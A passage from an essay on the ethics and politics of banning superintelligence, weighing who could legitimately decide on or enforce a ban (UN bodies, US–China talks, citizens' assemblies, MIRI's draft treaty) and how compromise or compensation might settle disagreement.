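Suppose a proxy had a veto over lifting the ban, and she reasoned as Bostrom did in 2003, with a billion years at stake. Suppose also that a launch today carries a 10% risk and that research halves the risk every ten years. She would refuse as long as another year of research cut the risk by more than one in a billion, which would be true for about 227 years. If she expected the future to last only a million years, she would still refuse for about 128 years.

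She never wants a permanent ban, but nobody alive when the ban starts is likely to see it end. If research stalled, she would agree to a launch immediately, even at a risk of several per cent, because she would gain nothing by waiting. This assumes she thinks the long future depends on superintelligence. If she thought, like David, that humanity could last a million years without it, she might refuse for ever. A proxy veto would therefore make a very long ban more likely, and possibly a permanent one.

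The ban's wording could reverse this effect. In John and MacAskill's system, a law must pass both houses. Suppose the houses vote every ten years, and each time the lower house wants to lift the ban with probability 50% and the upper house with probability 20%, independently of each other and of earlier votes. If the lower house decided alone, the ban would have a 3% chance of surviving five votes under either wording. Requiring the upper house's agreement raises that chance to 59% if the ban has no end date, but lowers it to 1% if the ban lapses unless both houses renew it. Real votes would not be independent, but the example shows how an equally cautious upper house could prolong or shorten a ban depending on its wording.

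A suspensive veto would be safer than an absolute one. A proxy who could delay a launch for three years and make governments answer her objections in public could stop a hasty decision without imposing a permanent ban. Averchenkova and colleagues suggest a milder rule, borrowed from climate policy, requiring governments to consider a proxy's advice and explain publicly if they reject it.

### Whether future people would want open options

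Since a proxy can't know what future people will want, she might try to protect their freedom to choose. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open, in part by having major new laws lapse unless people renew them. It quotes Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Forethought's modern example is Intelsat, the international satellite network, which began under interim agreements. Other countries joined the United States partly because these agreements were temporary.

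Extinction would leave future generations with no options, and a permanent ban would deny them the important option of building superintelligence. A ban that each generation can renew or end keeps both building and waiting possible. It would also let some people not yet born vote for themselves instead of relying on a proxy. If a ban began now and came up for its second renewal after 38 years, roughly a third of the world's adults would have been born since it started.

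Future people probably would not all have an interest in keeping options open. Those who would exist only if superintelligence were launched early gain nothing from a delay, because other people would be born instead. Some options are also better closed. Few people today wish their ancestors had left them free to own slaves, and someone who thinks that creating a superior mind is sacrilege would want to rule it out for everyone. And if a launch remains possible, one reckless generation could wipe out all later ones.

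Still, later generations can turn down an option they have but may be unable to recover one they have lost. A proxy who knows nothing else about the people she speaks for therefore has some reason to prefer a renewable ban to an early launch or a permanent ban. Keeping those options open would burden people alive now, some of whom would die during the delay. A proxy for future people has no duty to count those deaths, which is a good reason not to let her decide alone.

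## Whether any world body could decide

If a proxy for future people shouldn't decide alone, some other body has to decide. The sceptic's third premise is that no body has the authority to decide for everyone. Legitimacy means the right to decide for others, and a body could have an excellent claim to that right even if everyone ignored it. A state with enough chips and soldiers could end a ban without any such right.

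### What could give a world body the right to decide

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They thought the consent of states was too weak a test, because many governments don't represent their people, and world democracy was too strong, because nothing like it exists. They consider a global institution legitimate if democratic states go on consenting to it, it respects the most basic human rights, it brings benefits people couldn't otherwise get, and it roughly keeps to its own rules and aims. It must also reveal enough about its work for outsiders to check all this and press for changes.

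By this standard, a body running a ban on superintelligence wouldn't need China's consent to be legitimate, since China isn't a democracy, though the ban would hardly work without China. The standard suits institutions that act repeatedly, because people can judge their record and correct their mistakes. A body that had enforced a ban well for ten years would still have no record of ending one, and if the launch of a superintelligence proved disastrous, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake.

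Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, argued in 1999 that international organisations are not democratic and are unlikely to become so. Citizens barely control their own government's foreign policy, and they lose more of that control when governments hand decisions to international bodies. Each person also has less say as the number of citizens grows. If everyone alive addressed a world meeting for one minute, the speeches would take about 15,600 years, longer than the reflection MacAskill imagined. Dahl described such organisations as systems of bargaining among officials, but he thought they might still be worth having. His argument supports the sceptic only if a decision this large must be democratic to be justified.

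According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that, taken seriously, the principle would give practically everybody a vote on practically everything. Giving everybody a vote seems absurd for a local bus route but about right for superintelligence, since a launch could kill anyone and a ban could deny anyone a cure. The principle therefore counts against a decision by one company or one country, though it doesn't establish who has the right to organise the vote.

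A group also can't settle by voting who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may vote. Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983. In 1918 most Irish constituencies elected supporters of independence. Voters across the whole United Kingdom would probably have refused it, and those in the north-east of Ireland did. Another vote couldn't have settled which of those electorates should count. Making all of humanity the electorate removes the argument about borders, but a government can still object that its own citizens are the right people to ask. Outvoting that government wouldn't answer the objection, because the result is binding only if humanity is the right electorate.

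### The General Assembly and human cloning

Each member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and important questions need a two-thirds majority of those voting for or against. Outside the UN's own budget and internal affairs, the Assembly can only make recommendations. Its attempt to ban human cloning is the closest precedent for a vote on superintelligence.

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to prepare a treaty against cloning human babies. Hardly any government wanted to allow this, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain, Belgium, China and others wanted to permit. In November 2003 an Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question, and a year later governments gave up on a treaty.

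They settled for the Declaration on Human Cloning, which the Assembly adopted in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", so each government could decide for itself what that covered. Britain immediately said it would continue its research. In 2013 scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, although the United States had voted for the declaration.

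The 84 votes were 71% of those cast for or against, and came from 44% of the UN's 191 members at the time. The vote wasn't a verdict in the sense used here, because it didn't settle what anyone would do. Governments agreed on a narrow ban but failed to enact it because enough of them preferred no treaty to one that didn't also ban research cloning. A treaty on superintelligence could fail the same way if some governments insisted that it cover precursors, such as systems that automate AI research. Cloning was also an easier case, because few people stood to profit from cloned babies.

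### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that can order every member state to do something. A binding resolution needs nine of its fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto it. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to international peace.

The UN Security Council usually issues binding orders in response to a particular conflict, but it has occasionally made rules for the whole world. In 2001 it required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. In 2004, in Resolution 1540, it required them to outlaw attempts by private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A resolution ordering states to stop companies from building superintelligence could follow that model. India objected in 2004 that the Council was taking on the role of a legislature. Resolution 1540 was easier for the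 five permanent members to accept because it did not restrict their own weapons. A superintelligence ban that exempted their military laboratories would leave out some of the most dangerous projects.

Any of the five could stop such a ban from starting. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so an American veto is very likely at present.

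Any of the five could also stop the ban from ending. The lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993. If a resolution has no end date, it stays in force until the Council votes to end it, and one permanent member can block that vote. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990. By the late 1990s Russia and France wanted to relax them, but the United States and Britain refused to end them. The Council lifted most of the sanctions only in May 2003, after an invasion removed the Iraqi government. An open-ended ban on superintelligence would give each of the five governments the permanent veto that worries the sceptic. Since the Iraq sanctions, the Council has put end dates on many of its sanctions, so that continuing them takes a new vote.

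### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and report each year on research findings. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel covers only non-military AI, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a series of meetings of governments, companies and others, planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, and participants don't vote on policy.

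The panel could judge whether there was broad scientific consensus on safety, the first condition in the Statement on Superintelligence. Its 40 scientists from every region would have a better claim to make that judgment than a company's own researchers. But they couldn't assess a military project, and a government that voted against the panel's membership might not accept its findings.

### The US–China dialogue

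Any ban would need both China and the United States, which together have most of the world's AI computing capacity. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's announcement after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council described an "AI Dialogue". In both announcements, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

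Neither version mentions limits on development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first round of the US-China AI dialogue in September, and the governments set the next for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent's aims included avoiding misunderstandings and sharing ways to test advanced models, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the planned channel to work, both governments would first have to make their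 own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He thought America led but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA did not find the agreement in any of the written statements, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened restrictions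 on remote access to advanced chips, a move China opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The dialogue does badly on Buchanan and Keohane's standard. Other democracies have not consented to let these two governments decide for them, and outsiders can't check an unwritten agreement. But a ban may have to begin there, and there is some room for one. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on a forum in Hong Kong, describes Chinese experts rejecting American executives' calls to slow AI down. One of them, the government adviser Gao Wen, wanted instead to restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Many supporters of a ban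 worry about the same systems.

### National bills

Unlike the UN, national parliaments answer to voters who can remove them, and have courts and police to enforce their laws. Miotti's group, ControlAI, had a parliamentary lawyer's help in writing the British bill that Alex Sobel introduced. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the bill as a first step towards an international agreement. Under the bill, Britain would begin negotiating that agreement and would monitor and restrict precursors to superintelligence at home. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government won't back the bill but was considering narrower measures against risks to national security.

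Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders was the first prominent U.S. politician to call for an outright ban. His proposal would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor advanced systems and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, and would set prison terms of up to 20 years for people who broke the ban.

These laws would not apply abroad. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) lists companies' ability to pick the most convenient jurisdiction as one obstacle to governing AI democratically. An American ban would still have worldwide effects, because it would cover most of the computing capacity. Congress, which only Americans elect, could therefore halt much of the world's work on superintelligence, then allow it again without consulting anyone else.

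Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, shares Miotti's view that no state has an interest in anyone building superintelligence, and concludes that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. Most governments would probably agree to ban a technology that nobody could control, but they might disagree about whether a particular project fitted that description, as they did about which kinds of cloning offended human dignity.

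### A global citizens' assembly

All these bodies represent governments or a single nation's voters. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argues for involving randomly chosen people instead. In August 2026 Landemore worried that there might not be time for several years of assemblies. She proposed starting with the fastest method and revising the results later using slower, more thorough ones.

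ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI and show where regions disagreed. People would then discuss and correct the draft online, with help from AI facilitators. The national and global assemblies described earlier would come last, with referendums where possible. Ideally the UN would convene the global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the text.

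The opening consultation looks feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within a week. Landemore admits that users aren't a fair sample of humanity. She also cites an Economist investigation that found AI models often hold more extreme values than the average respondent in any of 88 countries, so their summaries could distort what people said. The companies running the consultation would also have an interest in its outcome. Landemore replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. That is a fair defence of a text people can amend, but it wouldn't hold if the text led to a launch that killed the people it had left out.

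She doesn't expect the result to bind anyone legally. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it would gain influence as governments and campaigners cited it. States that ignored it might lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. The countries that control the chips would have to restrict those supplies, but the United States, which has most of the chips, is one of the countries the text would need to restrain.

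### Assurance without a world government

Landemore and Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, answer the worry about enforcement by comparing the AI race to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag and will hunt it if she trusts the other to do the same. On this view, an assembly could build that trust, and no world government would be needed to punish those who defect.

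Suppose two countries each choose between holding back and racing. The table gives the value of the result to either one of them.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If one country thinks the other will hold back with probability p, it does better by holding back when 4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3. A country that puts p at 60% will race, even though both countries would be better off if both held back. If citizens from both countries publicly recommended a pause, each government would know that the other faced the same pressure, and that might raise p above two-thirds. Once both countries held back, neither would gain by starting to race.

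This depends on mutual restraint being worth more (4) than racing alone (3). If racing alone were worth 5, because the winner could dominate the loser, each country would race whatever it expected the other to do, and no assurance would help. Governments that fear losing control of AI have payoffs more like those in the table than governments that mainly fear losing to a rival.

Promises are also weak evidence in this game. A country that intends to race still gains if the other holds back (3 instead of 2), so it would promise restraint whatever it planned to do, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out about games of this kind in 1990. Citizens chosen by lot have less reason to deceive, but they don't control what their governments do. Inspectors in data centres would raise p more reliably. More racers make the problem harder. If five developers each needed all four others to hold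 back, each of the four would have to be just over 90% likely to do so.

### Mandate, expertise and closed societies

The members of a global assembly chosen by lottery would resemble the world's population, but nobody would have authorised them to act for it. People who disagreed with their decisions couldn't vote them out, as they can with elected representatives. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on random selection and deliberation, and should look at the lasting publics that shape how people act together. A global assembly would disband after a few months, so if a government ignored its advice, somebody else would have to organise the protest.

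The members' lack of expertise matters less if the assembly leaves technical findings to others. The UN panel could report how likely a system was to fail, and the assembly could judge whether that risk was acceptable. Members would still have to decide whom to believe if the scientists disagreed.

Participation from closed societies is harder to arrange. About two-fifths of the world's people live in countries classed as not free by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights. Their governments could keep organisers out, pick the participants or punish them for what they said. The consultation Landemore wants to start with would have a gap in mainland China, where none of the three chatbots operates. Chinese companies could fill it, but under rules set by their government.

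In an assembly of 1,000 members chosen in proportion to population, China would have about 170. If they all voted as their government instructed, lifting a ban by a two-thirds majority would require votes from 80% of the other members if the government opposed it, and 60% if the government supported it. Leaving China out would avoid this but deny a sixth of humanity a say.

### Joining advice to authority

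At present, the scientific panel could advise on safety and a global assembly could advise on what risks people would accept, but neither could bind a government. The Security Council could bind every government, but it has a poor claim to speak for humanity because five of its members hold vetoes. The US and China could make a ban effective between themselves, but they would have no right to decide for other countries. Only national parliaments both listen to their citizens and bind them, and each can do so only for its own country.

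Governments could try to connect these bodies. For example, the five permanent members could promise not to veto a resolution lifting the ban if the panel and the assembly both supported it. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed a similar promise for cases of mass atrocity. More than a hundred governments have backed it, but the United States, Russia and China have not. Since these three won't give up the veto over mass atrocities abroad, they are unlikely to give it up over a technology they expect to determine how powerful they are.

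Lifting a ban also takes less authority than the sceptic supposes, because a Council that repealed its own prohibition wouldn't be ordering anyone to build superintelligence. But each state could then license a launch under its own laws, exposing everybody else to the risk. The third premise is much more convincing when applied to such a licence than to the repeal. The Council could instead authorise a single supervised project and keep the ban for everyone else, but that would stretch its powers a long way. It has authorised wars that put unwilling people's lives at risk, such as the one to free Kuwait in 1991, but never anything that put everyone's lives at risk.

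## Imposing the decision on peoples who reject it

Whichever body decided, some people would reject the result. A launch would impose the risk on people who had refused it, while a ban would deny others the cures they wanted and that a superintelligence might find. A fixed delay would first withhold those cures and then impose the risk. If 5% of the world's people rejected any launch and another 5% rejected any ban, each of the four options would override at least 400 million people.

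A country that launches a superintelligence can't limit the risk of extinction to its own citizens, so countries that oppose the launch would face it too.

Imposing a launch isn't quite like imposing a ban. A failed launch kills people who would otherwise have lived, while under a ban people die of illnesses they already have, and most people think killing is worse than letting die. But a ban also stops others from helping, which is closer to blocking an ambulance than to failing to call one, so its supporters have to justify it too.

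### Four grounds for binding dissenters

John Locke thought that people are naturally free, so nobody may rule them without their consent. He also thought they could consent tacitly, on one reading by staying in a country and enjoying its benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) recounts David Hume's reply that a man carried aboard a ship against his will doesn't consent to the captain's rule by declining to jump into the sea. This reply applies even more strongly to a worldwide decision, since people can sometimes leave a country but not the planet. The usual objection to requiring real consent is that anyone could then refuse a perfectly just authority, out of spite or to enjoy its benefits without sharing the burdens.

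Thomas Christiano bases authority on fair procedure instead. People disagree about justice, and each sees it partly through her own interests, so treating them as equals means giving them an equal say. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, citizens owe obedience to a democratic assembly because it pools everyone's equal rights, and anyone who defies it puts her own judgement above everybody else's. But Christiano thinks the argument works only where people have roughly equal stakes, and he doubts that they do in the world as a whole. He also thinks a majority loses its authority when it violates basic rights, and a vote to risk everybody's life might violate them even if the procedure were fair.

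Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate for someone if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. A government with no AI experts might be more likely to avoid killing its own citizens if it obeyed international inspectors. A government with better experts than the inspectors would have no duty to obey them, so the inspectors could have legitimate authority over some governments and not others. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* objects that Raz's test doesn't capture what makes a democracy legitimate. A well-informed dictator could pass it. Ruth and David would also find it hard to apply the test to a ban, because they disagree about whether future people give them any reasons at all.

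The remaining ground for imposing the decision is preventing harm to others, which John Stuart Mill considered the only good reason to coerce a competent adult. Coercion on this ground doesn't require authority. A stranger may grab the arm of a man about to fire into a crowd without having any right to command him, and a coalition might likewise be justified in stopping a dangerous project even if nobody had a duty to obey the coalition.

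This supports the sceptic's reply that forbidding a gamble with other people's lives takes less authority than permitting one. So a ban could be justified even if the sceptic's third premise is true. But the same reasoning limits how long the ban would stay justified. If research cut the risk to one in a billion, the coalition would have no more right to stop a launch than to ground the world's airliners.

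### How much risk people may impose

Ordinary life would be impossible if people needed permission for every risk they imposed on others. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated a one in 10,000 yearly risk of death as roughly the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public. Launching a superintelligence with a 1% risk of death would impose 100 years of that maximum risk at once, and regulators are stricter still where one accident could kill many people.

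Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether people might impose risks as long as they paid for any harm. He saw that payment afterwards doesn't remove the fear beforehand, and that nobody can compensate the dead. If superintelligence killed everyone, there would also be nobody left to make the payment. Payment in advance is possible but expensive. American regulators value safety measures at roughly $10 million for each death avoided. At that rate, compensating everyone for a 0.1% risk of death would take $10,000 a person, or about $80 trillion, which is most of a year's world output. Poor people would probably accept less, but it would be unfair to use their poverty to buy their agreement cheaply. Payment also can't secure the agreement of people who refuse any price.

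Nozick also thought that people who forbid someone with epilepsy to drive must compensate that person, because driving is a normal part of life. But he thought they owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on others or running an unusually dangerous factory. On this view, people who banned superintelligence would owe its developers nothing.

T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. He compares individuals' complaints one by one and doesn't let many small benefits add up to outweigh one person's death. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he denied that a victim's complaint is weaker because the harm was unlikely, though the odds affect how much care others must take. Some later philosophers in his tradition instead compare people's prospects before the risk is taken. That comparison can favour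 launching superintelligence, as it did in Bostrom's model.

If a vaccine killed one person in 10,000 and everybody took it, about 800,000 people would die so that others could benefit. Launching a superintelligence with a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone would give each person the same risk, but would almost certainly kill nobody. Supporters can say that the launch doesn't sacrifice some people for the rest, while opponents can answer that a failure would leave no survivors and no descendants.

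Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to be exposed to danger by others, but that this right can be overridden when the danger is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but nearly all of them gain from being able to drive. An international project to build superintelligence might come close to meeting his standard if it shared the benefits with everyone, while a company that kept the profits and exposed everyone else to the risk would not.

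### Three hard cases

A child born in Nigeria can expect to live about 55 years, 30 fewer than a child born in Japan. A poor country that hopes superintelligence will bring cures and growth has a serious complaint against a ban, particularly if it isn't endangering anyone itself. But much of the gap in life expectancy comes from lacking things rich countries already have, such as clean water and decent clinics, and a superintelligence controlled in Washington or Beijing might not close it. The complaint is therefore a better argument for helping poor countries than for building superintelligence, though it would still stand if the countries enforcing the ban offered no help.

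A people whose religion forbids building superintelligence can refrain from building it. Stopping everyone else on religious grounds is harder to justify, just as people who don't eat pork may not close other people's butchers. They have a better argument under Hansson's test. If they want none of the benefits, the system of risk doesn't work to their advantage, and offering them cures or machines wouldn't change that. Once the risk was negligible, they would have a strong claim to live without the technology but a weak claim to forbid it. Even letting them live without it would be difficult if a superintelligence came to run the world around them.

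The terminally ill are the most difficult case. Suppose a woman has a year to live, and a launch would carry a 1% risk of death for everyone and, if it went well, a 50% chance of curing her in time. The ban would take away her 49.5% chance of survival, while the launch would expose a healthy objector to a 1% risk of death. If people compare their prospects before the outcome is known, her complaint is much stronger, and no payment could make up for her death.

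However, her right to take an untested drug does not give her a right to put it in the town's water. The harm principle and the consent theory both favour the objector here. I don't expect a theory to remove the conflict, because both people are asking not to die for the other's sake. Delay is easier to defend while the risk is falling quickly than when people are waiting only because nobody will make the decision.

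### A coalition led by the United States and China

The most detailed plan for enforcing a ban is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI published it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would make decisions unanimously, and a technical body under it would do the monitoring. Other member countries could suggest amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them.

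Under the limits in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers could not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took. They would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors to use more than 10²². Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them into monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI, and specialised work such as medical diagnosis could continue.

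Members would also restrict research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips because, according to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. After ten years at that rate, developers would need only 1/59,000 of the original amount, so a limit on large computers alone would achieve little.

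To check compliance, the coalition would track chips from the factory, station inspectors at data centres and interview researchers. Any member could ask for short-notice inspections of another, with a limit of 20 a year in each country, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. The plan's designers accept that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's lead and creating powers that a government could abuse.

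Under MIRI's proposal, countries that stayed out of the coalition could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If they joined, they would get access to the coalition's computers, along with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. If a country outside the coalition tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb it. A member could strike on "credible evidence", and the Council would review the strike afterwards. The member would have to state its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had gone.

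The draft treats such strikes as self-defence under the UN Charter. Many international lawyers would disagree, because the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run isn't one. A treaty also can't bind a country that hasn't accepted it. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another's strikes, but a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would have made no such promise.

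Of the four grounds, only harm prevention could justify force against an outsider, because the outsider has not consented, has no say in a Council of two, and may have no reason to trust the two members' judgement. Harm prevention could justify attacking a project that was close to succeeding, if the attack were less dangerous than the project. It is a much less convincing reason to restrict trade with a poor country that has no such project and has only declined to sign. Some countries would join only to escape the sanctions. A promise made to avoid terrible harm can still be binding, as when soldiers surrender in return for their lives, but that does not make its terms fair.

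### Comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

MIRI modelled parts of its draft on the 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. The two differ considerably in what they require of powerful states and of states that have not joined.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives up the technology | Members other than the five recognised nuclear powers | All members, including the US and China |
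| What members receive | Access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks | Access to supervised chips and permitted AI |
| Who can amend it | A majority that includes the five nuclear powers and the nuclear agency's board members | The US and China, by consensus |
| How a member leaves | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters |
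| Force against outsiders | No provision | Sabotage or military action as a last resort |

In *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI stresses that the plan would stop superpowers as well as terrorists, and prefers to compare it to the alliance against Hitler, in which old enemies fought a common threat. The draft agreement treats countries more equally than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in what they may build, but less equally in who decides. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining that treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it, yet the treaty survived. A single superintelligence built outside the coalition could defeat the purpose of MIRI's agreement, which is why its terms for outsiders are much harsher.

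### Whether a ban would have to stop economic growth

Goldstein and Salib think a long reflection could require coercion that reaches far beyond any one technology. The economies of free societies tend to grow, and growth brings radical change. At 3% a year, they calculate, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years (exact compounding gives about 369). To spend those two centuries preparing for such a change, people would have to prevent it in the meantime, which would mean blocking even modest growth. If the long reflection instead means the debate that liberal societies already have, Goldstein and Salib can't see what its supporters are adding.

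That is a good objection to pausing history until people have worked out what is valuable, but a ban on superintelligence is far narrower. Even if the ban cut growth from 3% to 2%, the economy would be about 52 times larger after 200 years, and MIRI expects the halt it proposes to last decades rather than centuries. Liberals also accept limits on activities that endanger others. Schmidt argues in *The Freedom of Future People* that liberalism can justify some restrictions on people alive today to protect the freedom of later generations, as with climate change.

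The cost could be much higher if advanced AI would have sped up growth. An economy growing at 10% a year reaches 6.7 times its original size in 20 years, compared with 1.8 times at 3%. A poor country would have reason to resent losing that difference, although nobody knows whether AI short of superintelligence could deliver much of it.

Growth would also make a narrow ban harder to enforce. A secret project that would cost 1% of world output today would cost about 0.003% after 200 years of 3% annual growth, even if the technology never became cheaper. If training methods also kept improving, Scher and colleagues expect ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. The ban can therefore leave most people alone only if its restrictions on research are effective.

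## Compromise and compensation instead of one verdict

People who would reject any single decision about superintelligence might still accept a deal. In a compromise, each side settles for less than it wants. For example, if one country wants to launch now and another wants to wait forty years, they might settle on twenty. With compensation, one side gets its way and gives the other something for its loss. In both cases, each side only has to prefer the deal to what would happen without one, even if they still disagree about what would be best.

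*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible only because people's moral views differ. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul gives up meat. Both think the exchange makes the world better, even though Paul still thinks animals don't matter morally and Victoria still cares more about animals than about poverty.

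Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to opposing campaigns on gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so if both would rather Oxfam got the $2,000, they can agree to send it there. AI companies and campaigners for a ban could likewise agree to spend part of their lobbying budgets on cancer research. A website called Repledge planned to match Democratic and Republican donors in this way in 2012, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

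### Whether the winners have to pay

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Few large policies meet that standard. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker one, which a policy meets if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do. If a new machine earns a factory's owners $10 million and costs its workers $6 million in wages, it passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. It is a Pareto improvement only if the owners pay the workers at least $6 million.

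Kaldor thought that whether to compensate the losers was a question for politicians, not economists. But the sceptic's second premise concerns what the losers have reason to accept, and a hypothetical payment gives them no such reason. The test also tends to favour the rich if it measures gains and losses by what people would pay. A dying billionaire could offer a fortune for an early launch, while a subsistence farmer could offer almost nothing to prevent one.

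### A bargain between a builder and an objector

Suppose one country wants to launch a superintelligence and another fears it. Launching today would be worth $100 billion to the builder, and each year of delay reduces that value by $4 billion. The objector would need $120 billion to accept the risk of a launch today, but safety research halves that sum every five years. If they can't agree, a ban stays in force and neither country gains or loses anything.

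| Launch after | Worth to the builder | Objector needs | Payments both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100 | 120 | None |
| 5 years | 80 | 60 | 60 to 80 |
| 10 years | 60 | 30 | 30 to 60 |
| 20 years | 20 | 7.5 | 7.5 to 20 |

An immediate launch fails the Kaldor–Hicks test, and a launch in ten years passes it. The ten-year delay also gives the two countries the most to share, $30 billion. If they split that evenly, the builder pays $45 billion.

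The next table shows how the payment for a ten-year delay changes with what happens if the talks fail.

| If talks fail | Builder's result | Objector's result | Payments both would accept | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ban stays | 0 | 0 | Builder pays 30 to 60 | Builder pays 45 |
| The builder launches now | 100 | −120 | Objector pays 40 to 90 | Objector pays 65 |
| A careless race begins | 40 | −130 | Anything from the builder paying 20 to the objector paying 100 | Objector pays 40 |

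The best plan is a ten-year delay in every row, and only the payment changes. The economist Ronald Coase made a similar argument in 1960 about factories and their neighbours. His argument assumes that bargaining costs nothing and that both sides can afford to pay. If the builder is free to launch and the objector can raise only $10 billion, the objector can buy at most two and a half years of delay.

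When the alternative is a race, the countries can agree to a delay of up to 15 years without either paying the other. They could also toss a coin between an immediate supervised launch and a permanent ban. On average that would be worth $50 billion to the builder and cost the objector the equivalent of $60 billion, and both results are better than the race. Ord suggests such lotteries for choices that people can't split, though the loser would be tempted to ignore the toss.

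### Dealing before anyone knows who will win

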